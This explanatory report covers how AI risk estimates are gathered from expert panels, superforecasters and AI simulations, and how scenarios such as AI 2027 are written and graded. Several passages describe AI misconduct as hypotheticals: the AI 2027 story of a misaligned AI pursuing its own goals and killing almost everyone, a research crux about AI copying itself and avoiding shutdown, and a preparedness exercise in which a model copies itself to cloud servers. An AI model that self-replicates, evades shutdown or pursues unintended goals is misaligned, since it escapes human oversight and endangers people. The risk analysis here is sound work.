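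Simulated experts make shared errors more likely. They can fill in thousands of estimates, which no panel of humans would do, and some participants in the workshop wanted to find out whether they could replace human experts. But they are built on the technology whose risks they estimate. If Claude's estimates of how much AI helps criminals are too low, all eight of the cyber models that no human panel worked on share the error, and comparing those models wouldn't reveal it.

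## Probabilities from experts, forecasters and AI systems

Most of the numbers in AI risk models come from people's judgment. Researchers can also ask people directly how likely a harm is, without using a risk model. Jackson and colleagues list three possible sources of estimates: specialists in the subject, generalist forecasters with a good record, and AI models used to simulate experts. People's estimates of how likely the worst harms are have differed by a factor of more than 100, and weeks of discussion have barely narrowed the gap.

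### How an elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from people and combining them. Typically, participants write down their estimates and reasons alone, discuss them with the others, and revise their answers if they want to before the organisers combine the results. Participants write first because the most senior or most confident person can sway the others in an open discussion. The discussion can then reveal that people disagree only about what the question means, as they sometimes do. If one expert counts laboratory accidents as human-caused epidemics and another doesn't, their estimates will differ even if they agree about everything else.

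In a Delphi study, participants discuss a question anonymously over several rounds. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran one with 272 AI experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so they could spread the points out if they were unsure how severe the harm would be. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's answers, the anonymous comments and a summary of those comments, and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

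SaferAI's experts gave ranges as well as best guesses. Murray and colleagues took this approach from IDEA, a protocol that aims to reduce overconfidence. People are less likely to give too narrow a range if they have just had to imagine how high a figure could go.

### Means and medians

The way organisers combine the answers can matter more than the discussion. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean is 9.3%, which is higher than four of the five answers. Some researchers prefer the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, and here it is 1.6%. Changing a single answer affects the three very differently:

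| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 9.3% | 1.6% |
| Highest answer is 80% instead of 40% | 1% | 17.3% | 1.8% |
| Lowest answer is 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 1% | 9.3% | 0.4% |

When experts estimate the probability of a rare disaster, most answers are often near zero and a few are high, so the mean tends to be well above the median. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability to use. The median is safer if a high estimate might come from someone who misread the question, but it can hide a worried minority. If three of five experts said 1% and the other two were certain of disaster, the median would still be 1%.

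Medians also don't follow the rules of probability. The median answers to two related questions may come from different people, so adding or multiplying them gives only a rough result.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants estimated the risk of human extinction from AI, nuclear war and other causes, and also answered short-range questions that the institute could score later. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was about 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

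The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was almost the same. The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by AI and about seven times for extinction by nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and biological threats. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about how dangerous the world is, or how to think about small probabilities, rather than about AI.

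Who took part also affected the result. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people work on preventing human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast may reflect who stays in a months-long argument about extinction as much as what experts in general believe.

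The institute offered money for persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Participants who commented on the announcement partly blamed the format, in which they argued in writing with people they knew mostly by username. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came.

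A question's wording can matter more than who answers it. In a related survey, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by this. That seems likely, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

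### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The institute recruited the concerned experts through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

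The concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

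They disagreed much more about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The sceptics therefore did not think AI was harmless. But some of this agreement comes from the wider definition, so it does not show that the groups differed only about timing.

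The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best cruxes that would be resolved by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

Cruxes like this are hard to find because a consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to raise their forecast on average. If they did, they should raise it now. For example, a sceptic at 0.12% might see a 10% chance that METR will find the dangerous abilities. If finding them would raise the sceptic's forecast to 0.75%, not finding them would have to lower it to 0.05%, since 0.1 × 0.75% + 0.9 × 0.05% = 0.12%. (The numbers other than 0.12% are invented.) If both sides think the finding equally likely,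 neither expects the gap to shrink on average. A good crux therefore has to be something they predict differently, but most of their disagreement was about events after 2030.

New data may do more than argument to bring forecasts together. In the later survey about epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute showed respondents the results of the Active Site laboratory trial and one another's forecasts, and their forecasts then moved noticeably closer together. But because respondents saw both, some may just have moved towards the group. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds.

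### A condition that came true early

Forecasters can also be wrong about how soon a condition will be met. The estimates of 0.3% for an epidemic in 2028, and 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The median respondent expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

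The two probabilities have to fit together:

P(epidemic) = P(match) × P(epidemic | match) + P(no match) × P(epidemic | no match)

An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the virologists, can think a match at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. On learning that AI had matched them, that expert should have raised the estimate to 1.5%, unless something else had changed. The figures are medians, so it's possible that no single expert held both views. But anyone who quoted 0.3% as the current risk after April 2025 was using an estimate based on a match being unlikely.

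The difference between estimates with and without precautions may be more useful than the absolute numbers. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. This reduction of about two-thirds would be the same if the experts had overestimated both risks by the same factor, but they could also have misjudged the safeguards.

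### The Delphi panel's estimates

The experts in the Delphi study of 24 risks gave some of the highest estimates so far. They considered a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and companies take no additional precautions against AI risks. On average they gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by September 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities, a category that covers deception, cyberattacks, weapons design and self-copying. Their average estimates were 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 18.0% for concentration of power. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average was 10% or more.

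Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from these figures. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the risks mostly occurred together, it could be little more than 20%. They are probably correlated, and some overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

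The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 7% for competition between AI developers. The estimates for all 24 risks stayed at 5% or above. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the precautions short, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

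### Slow and rapid progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has the advantage of surveying its members repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Among the experts in an earlier wave, the institute counted 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank staff.

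In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%. Assuming that such an event happens, both groups gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. They thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

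For other questions, the panel considered two scenarios for AI in 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow-progress scenario, but can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid-progress one. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The cybercrime figures are losses reported to the FBI.

| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
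|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts' forecasts of cybercrime losses in 2031 are 52% higher in the scenario with rapid AI progress. Their forecasts for 2026 also differ between the scenarios, by 24%, even though AI progress from 2027 to 2030 can't cause losses in 2026. The experts presumably reasoned that if AI is very advanced in 2030, it must already be progressing quickly now. Some of the 52% gap therefore comes from what the scenario implies about the present, so slowing AI down from here might not prevent all of the extra losses.

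Even if AI progress is rapid, the experts' median forecast is that losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, growing about 27% a year, and at that rate would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The medians imply growth of 22% a year with rapid progress and 14% with slow progress. The experts may be right that such fast growth can't last, and they did give a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more if progress is rapid. But they don't seem to have started from the recent trend and then added the effect of better AI.

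The panel also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count towards the forecast because the models had already been released. The 50% is therefore not the chance of any serious government intervention.

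The institute itself once misdescribed a LEAP question. It had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress, but at first it presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. The two can differ greatly. If every panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance but thinks another outcome is more likely, the share who will pick rapid progress as the most likely outcome is 0%. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error.

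### Why the two panels seem to disagree

Multiplying the LEAP experts' medians (0.62 × 0.25) gives roughly a 15% chance of a major harm event by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from just one type of risk, and its definition of catastrophe starts at a million deaths rather than LEAP's 50. The panel's estimate should be the lower of the two, because it covers a worse disaster with fewer possible causes and less time to happen.

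| | LEAP | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | At least 50 | More than 1 million |
| Financial damage | $100 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Other harms | Not counted | Counted, such as the global collapse of democracy |
| Cause | Any AI-driven event | Dangerous capabilities |
| Precautions | Whatever people end up doing | No additional ones |
| Summary of answers | Median | Mean |
| Result | About 15% by 2031 | 21.5% by September 2030 |

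The assumption about precautions makes a big difference. LEAP's experts could allow for new laws and safeguards, while the Delphi experts had to assume there would be none. With pragmatic precautions, the Delphi figure is 12%, below LEAP's 15%. The two figures then no longer formally contradict each other, although they are still surprisingly close if one event is so much worse than the other.

It may not be much worse, because the financial thresholds are nearly the same. A cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody would count in both surveys. The Delphi threshold may even be easier to reach, because LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi study asked about harm over five years. An expert could therefore add up many smaller losses, and losses of $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years. At least one expert reasoned in yearly totals. Saeri and colleagues first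 set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after experts in a pilot test objected, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

The threshold for harm can greatly change a forecast. In January 2025, the crowd on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. LEAP's damage threshold is 100 times as high.

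The Delphi scale covers ten kinds of harm, so a total surveillance state or a worldwide breakdown of trust could count as a catastrophe even without deaths or financial losses. This breadth probably matters most for risks like concentration of power, but dangerous capabilities include persuasion and political strategy, so some experts may have had a political disaster in mind for that risk too.

Using the mean rather than the median probably raised the Delphi figure too. If three in five experts had said 5% and the rest 46%, the mean would be about 21% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, so a large gap between mean and median is plausible. Readers can check the size of the gap in the public data.

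The answer format may also have had an effect. People who divide points among categories tend to give every category something, and an expert with no idea who spread 100 points evenly over five levels would put 20 on catastrophe, which is very close to 21.5. But the experts' average severity was 3.49 out of 5, while an even spread would average 3, so they weren't simply spreading their points evenly.

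The last possible explanation is how the experts were chosen. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and they rated only the risks they worked on. People often choose to work on a risk because it worries them. LEAP's panel includes many economists and others with no special interest in catastrophe. A lack of forecasting practice among the specialists is a less convincing explanation, because LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly higher estimate (about 17% by 2031) than its experts did.

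Nobody has asked both panels the same question, so how much each difference contributes is unknown. The precautions and the financial threshold could explain most of the discrepancy even if the panels don't really disagree about AI. Either way, it would be a mistake to quote 21.5% as the chance that AI kills a million people by 2030.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains how to measure the ignorance that a single probability hides, using two numbers called belief and plausibility. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.)

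Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely a star is on the next roll.

- We know of one star on six sides. The evidence for a star therefore supports a belief of 1/6.
- One of the three sides we have seen has a star. If the hidden sides are similar, the probability is 1/3.
- Only two sides definitely have no star. The other four could all have one, so the plausibility is 4/6.

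The gap between belief and plausibility measures ignorance. If we saw every side of the die, all three numbers would be the same.

Lohn suggests describing an expert's view with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. The concerned group's initial 25% in the adversarial collaboration could reflect very different views. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance knows the odds exactly. An expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996 knows almost nothing, yet also arrives at 25%. The sceptics might even have had the same belief in catastrophe as the concerned group. If C were 0.0005 for both groups, the sceptics would arrive at 0.1% with N = 0.4995, and the concerned group at 25% with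 N = 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe.

This is a helpful way to locate a disagreement, but it is only a possible explanation of this one, because nobody asked the two groups these questions. Their known reasoning is evidence against it. The concerned group argued that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly. Lohn expects that their beliefs would have differed too.

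### The case for keeping probabilities

Combining experts is much harder with belief and plausibility. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% stand for, and on which of two standard rules the analyst uses:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
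| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4% | 4% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

Both rules multiply the experts' certainties, but they treat contradictions between experts differently. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, while Dempster's discards it and scales up the rest. Scaling up can produce absurd results. In a well-known example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and 1% certain of a brain tumour, while another is 99% certain of concussion and 1% certain of a tumour. Dempster's rule gives a tumour a certainty of 100%, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can lead to strange results and that none of them is always best.

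Probabilities also have practical advantages. We can use the Brier score to check a forecaster's probabilities over many questions, but there is no equally simple way to tell that a plausibility of 67% was too high. People making a decision also usually need one number. Suppose a star would cost us $100 and insurance against it costs $25. At a probability of 1/3, the expected loss is about $33, so the insurance is worth buying. With a belief of 1/6 and a plausibility of 4/6, the expected loss could be anywhere from about $17 to $67, so we would still have to choose a number in that range to decide.

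A forecaster can give a probability and still express ignorance by saying how much new evidence would change it. Suppose we have seen only some sides of a die and estimate a 1/3 chance of rolling a star. Seeing one more side would change our estimate to 1/2 if it had a star, or to 1/4 if it were blank. If we had instead rolled the die 10,000 times and seen a star a third of the time, another roll would barely change our estimate. The probability is 1/3 in both cases, but gathering more evidence is worthwhile only in the first.

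Plausibility figures can also mislead the public. The expert who knows almost nothing considers a catastrophe 99.7% plausible, and many people would take that as a prediction. Lohn says such alarmingly high figures might motivate more aggressive policies and doesn't seem to regard this as a drawback.

Lohn's brief still recommends that policymakers ask for probabilities, but it adds two questions, how strong the evidence for the harm is and how strong the evidence against it is. Asking them takes little effort and is sensible even for someone who never uses Dempster's rule. Lohn notes that the researchers who ran the adversarial collaboration have also come to favour giving such alternatives more weight, citing *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the journal version of their study.

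### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on some kinds of questions. In July 2026 they caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are only about events that haven't happened yet, because a model's training data might contain the answers to questions about the past.

Many ForecastBench questions concern share prices and other regularly updated statistics with long histories. An AI catastrophe has no such history, and a benchmark can only score forecasts once the outcome is known. Parity on ForecastBench is good evidence that AI can help with questions such as next year's cybercrime losses, but much weaker evidence that it can help estimate the risk of extinction by 2100. A superforecaster's record has the same limitation. Jackson and colleagues consider it an open question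 whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI model helps with a particular step in a cyberattack.

AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions, probably in part because many of the conditions never come true, so the questions provide little feedback. Forecasts of AI risk are often conditional. AI can work through combinations of conditions quickly, but this doesn't help much if the individual forecasts are poor.

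Researchers can check conditional forecasts for consistency without waiting for events. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of an epidemic, a 50% chance that AI passes some test, and a 1.5% chance of an epidemic if AI passes. The last two figures imply a risk of at least 0.75%, which contradicts the first. A researcher can run thousands of these checks on an AI forecaster in an afternoon, far more than a human expert would agree to. The checks can't establish accuracy, however, because a forecaster's answers can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong.

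AI models that simulate experts have a weaker record than AI forecasters. Jackson and colleagues report that some workshop participants worried there was little evidence the method works. Other researchers have found that language models can supply informative starting estimates for statistical models but are unreliable in some respects.

Asking many AI models, or one model many times, helps less than it seems to. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of their errors has a correlation of r. Averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

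r + (1 − r) / n

If the errors of a hundred forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts leaves 50.5% of the error variance of a single forecast, about the same as averaging two forecasts whose errors are unrelated. The correlation is probably higher among copies of one AI model, or among different models that learned from much the same text. Human panels also make correlated errors, especially when recruited through one social network, which is a good reason to ask superforecasters and economists as well as specialists in AI risk.

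Human and AI forecasts are also becoming harder to separate. In the Delphi study, a language model summarised the experts' comments for the next round, and what the summaries emphasised could have influenced how the experts revised their answers. Many experts presumably consult chatbots while filling in surveys. The more they do so, the less their agreement with an AI forecaster counts as independent confirmation.

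## Scenarios for harms without precedent

Experts can estimate the chance of a harm, such as an epidemic, only if somebody has thought of it. Writing a scenario is one way to find harms that nobody has imagined yet. It is also the first step in building a risk model, but a scenario can be useful without any numbers.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a year-by-year story about the future of AI. When he reached the years in which huge numbers of people talk to chatbots, he began to wonder what the chatbots would say about their own feelings, and what would shape those answers. He says in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) that he thought of the question only because he had reached that part of the story.

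Writing a scenario can also expose the assumptions behind a plan. Kokotajlo and several colleagues later tried to write a story in which the world slows AI development for long enough to make it safe, even if that takes much more than a few months. One of them, Eli Lifland, says in the podcast interview *50* (Filan, 2026) that they couldn't produce a realistic version because the international politics it required seemed implausible. Their attempt suggests that international politics is the part of a long pause that needs the most work.

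A third use of scenarios is to test plans. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. The answers are the same whether the chance of this happening is 1% or 20%.

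### One story or many

A single detailed story shows how one event could lead to the next. A set of contrasting scenarios, such as the slow and rapid progress that the LEAP panel considered, usually has less detail but covers more possibilities.

Plans based on one scenario can fail when something different happens. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, and the government prepared for one. But its plans hadn't allowed for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with Covid-19. A set of scenarios can be just as narrow if they are too alike. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios US emergency planners used in the 2000s were about terrorism.

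### How AI 2027 was written

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known AI scenario. It tells a single story that forks near the end. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full-time, and Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, but says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the others made the forecast.

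AI 2027 is a scenario that begins in the present, and each later stage is a guess at what would follow from the one before. It draws on trends, expert feedback and wargames, and was published with numerical forecasts.

In the story, AI gets steadily better at programming through 2026 and speeds up AI research. In early 2027 China steals the leading American company's model. AI then improves itself so quickly that by December it is far better than the best humans at every mental task. Staff see signs that it is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

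In one ending of AI 2027, the race continues. The AI designs successors that serve its own goals, robots build factories that build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works. AI 2027 treats the race ending as more likely. It includes the other partly to show what success might require, and partly because a single ending might have made the forecast seem too confident.

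The story drew directly on forecasts of computing power, which were made early. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, were made late. Lifland told Filan that these later forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning and led to few changes, because moving the story's events by a year would have taken a lot of work. The research published with the story therefore provides less independent support for its dates than a reader might assume.

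### The most likely year

When the project began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 in the scenario because they still considered it about the most likely single year (the mode).

A forecast's mode can be well before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. The mode is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of that year is only 23%, and the median is 2030.

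*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a post from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode, 2027, with a new median. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030, which looks like a delay of three to four years when measured from 2027, but the median had moved by only two to three years.

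### How AI 2027 has held up

The AI Futures Project checks whether events are still roughly following its AI 2027 scenario and then estimates how fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

In the story, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 75% of the story's pace, this would take 28 months, until the summer of 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until early 2028. Both dates assume that events keep following the same path at a constant fraction of that pace.

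The pace also depends on how one averages the predictions. For the 2025 predictions, averaging by category gave at most 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The two rounds of grading aren't quite comparable either, because the authors dropped some old predictions from the later one. The dropped predictions included the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which contained one of the worst misses. The authors expected the best score on a programming benchmark to rise from 72% to 85%, but it reached 74.5%.

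The story's predictions have been least accurate on politics and public opinion. In the story, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but it does not seem to have done so. The authors' biggest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, though they suspect it is a poor measure.

Time horizons provide another check. According to AI Futures Project, AI at the story's pace would reach an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours for public models, but at the easier 50% standard. If three weeks means 120 hours, public models are more than two doublings behind even by that standard, or nearly eight months at the current rate. Unreleased models may be closer.

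The authors grade their own predictions, and some of the grades require judgment. An independent website, *AI 2027 Tracker*, lists evidence for and against each prediction. The predictions that can be graded so far are mostly about capability, computing power and money. The catastrophe in the scenario comes later, so even a perfect record to date would be very weak evidence about whether that catastrophe will happen.

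### Readers and critics

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The reception was bigger than Lifland had expected, at around the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. Lifland and his co-authors had also turned the story into an exercise for groups to play through, and ran it more than 30 times. Participants included AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists.

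Many readers said the scenario felt like science fiction. Collier had that reaction to parts of it and asked Kokotajlo what a story offers that ordinary forecasts don't. He answered that writing out every step can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed.

Other critics checked the mathematics. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous blogger titotal with finding real problems in the model behind the dates, and the authors changed it. They also found an error in one of their own graphs of time horizons. Progress in 2025 was 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph but 104% of the pace on a corrected one. Lifland rejects titotal's broader argument that this kind of forecasting has little value. Both can be partly right, since a story can raise good questions even if the model behind its dates is poor. But technical appendices can make the whole story look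 better supported than it is.

Lifland told Filan that one disappointment was how few good rival scenarios appeared in response. The authors had hoped that people who disagreed would write them. As a result, readers had one vivid scenario and little that was equally detailed to compare it with.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In 2026 he went through it with Collier to check how accurate it had been.

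Kokotajlo's forecast did very well on technology. He predicted a boom in chatbots in 2023, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of AI agents that check one another's work. He also correctly predicted useful AI assistants in 2026. He foresaw the fight over American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he put it in 2024 and it began in 2022. If anything, he was too cautious about chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of users when there are now over a billion.

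He also wrongly predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024 and that companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy. The companies used programming and mathematics problems instead.

Kokotajlo's main prediction of harm was also his biggest miss. In the essay, AI propaganda and censorship become so powerful that political groups split into separate versions of the internet. He says he was probably wrong, but isn't sure, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He could check his chatbot predictions against products anyone can use, but there is no comparable record of how much AI propaganda has changed people's minds.

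One successful essay also can't establish that the method works. People still discuss it partly because so much of it came true, and they have forgotten most of the stories that didn't. Kokotajlo says that its success should raise confidence in *AI 2027* somewhat, but that the newer story is harder to get right because it includes more technological leaps.

### Why detail misleads

Adding details to a story makes it easier to picture and therefore more convincing, but cannot make it more likely to be true. Psychologists call the mistake of judging the more detailed story more likely the conjunction fallacy. For example, if five steps in the race ending each had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened (an invented figure), the chance of all five happening would be about 17%.

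| Step | Chance that the story is still right |
|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | 70% |
| China steals the leading model | 49% |
| The AI develops goals of its own | 34% |
| The committee votes to race on | 24% |
| The AI kills almost everyone | 17% |

A reader who finds every step plausible may think the ending is likely, even though it has about a one-in-six chance. The authors' actual estimates are lower for some steps. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals a 10% or 20% chance, and puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%. If the two are independent, together they put the chance of the full story below 10%.

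This argument casts much more doubt on the scenario than on the harm. The theft might not affect the outcome, and the chance of the other four steps all happening is 24%. There may also be other routes to the same disaster that nobody has written down.

A story that follows the most likely event at every step will be far too calm. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. In any given month, the best guess is that nothing extraordinary happens, but over three years the chance of at least one such event is 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶). Lifland thinks the authors should perhaps have included more wild events, but each would have given critics another unlikely detail to attack.

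Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and recommends stories as an addition to ordinary forecasts. An unlikely story can still be valuable if its lessons apply elsewhere. For example, an exercise about a runaway model might reveal that no agency can order a cloud company to switch off a server, a gap that would matter in many other emergencies. Britain's influenza plans were less useful because they depended on how the disease spreads, a detail that turned out to be different from what the plans assumed.

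### From stories to expected losses

Insurers and regulators can't judge how serious a risk is from a story alone. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having one group write disaster stories and another quantify the risks in them. It aims to counter what it calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened.

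Their model is an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. In one version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions specify the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind, and insurers have to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. For AI, the procedure would have six steps:

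1. An agency, which could be a public body, a nonprofit or an insurance firm, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, they follow real events and update their estimates for harms that have already occurred.
4. The agency combines the figures for imagined and observed harms into one estimate.
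5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats.

The basic calculation of expected yearly loss multiplies how often a catastrophe happens by its average damage. In a hypothetical case, if underwriters expect a $200 billion catastrophe once in 500 years, it adds $400 million to the expected yearly loss. If an analyst who never speculates has only a one-in-four chance of thinking of this catastrophe, their estimate would include, on average, $100 million of that $400 million.

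Carpenter and colleagues call the missing $300 million the analyst's bias, but they measure it against the underwriters' estimate, which could itself be wrong. If the catastrophe actually happens only once in 5,000 years, the correct figure is $40 million, and the analyst who didn't speculate is closer than the underwriters. The main results assume that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero, which is doubtful for events no one has seen.

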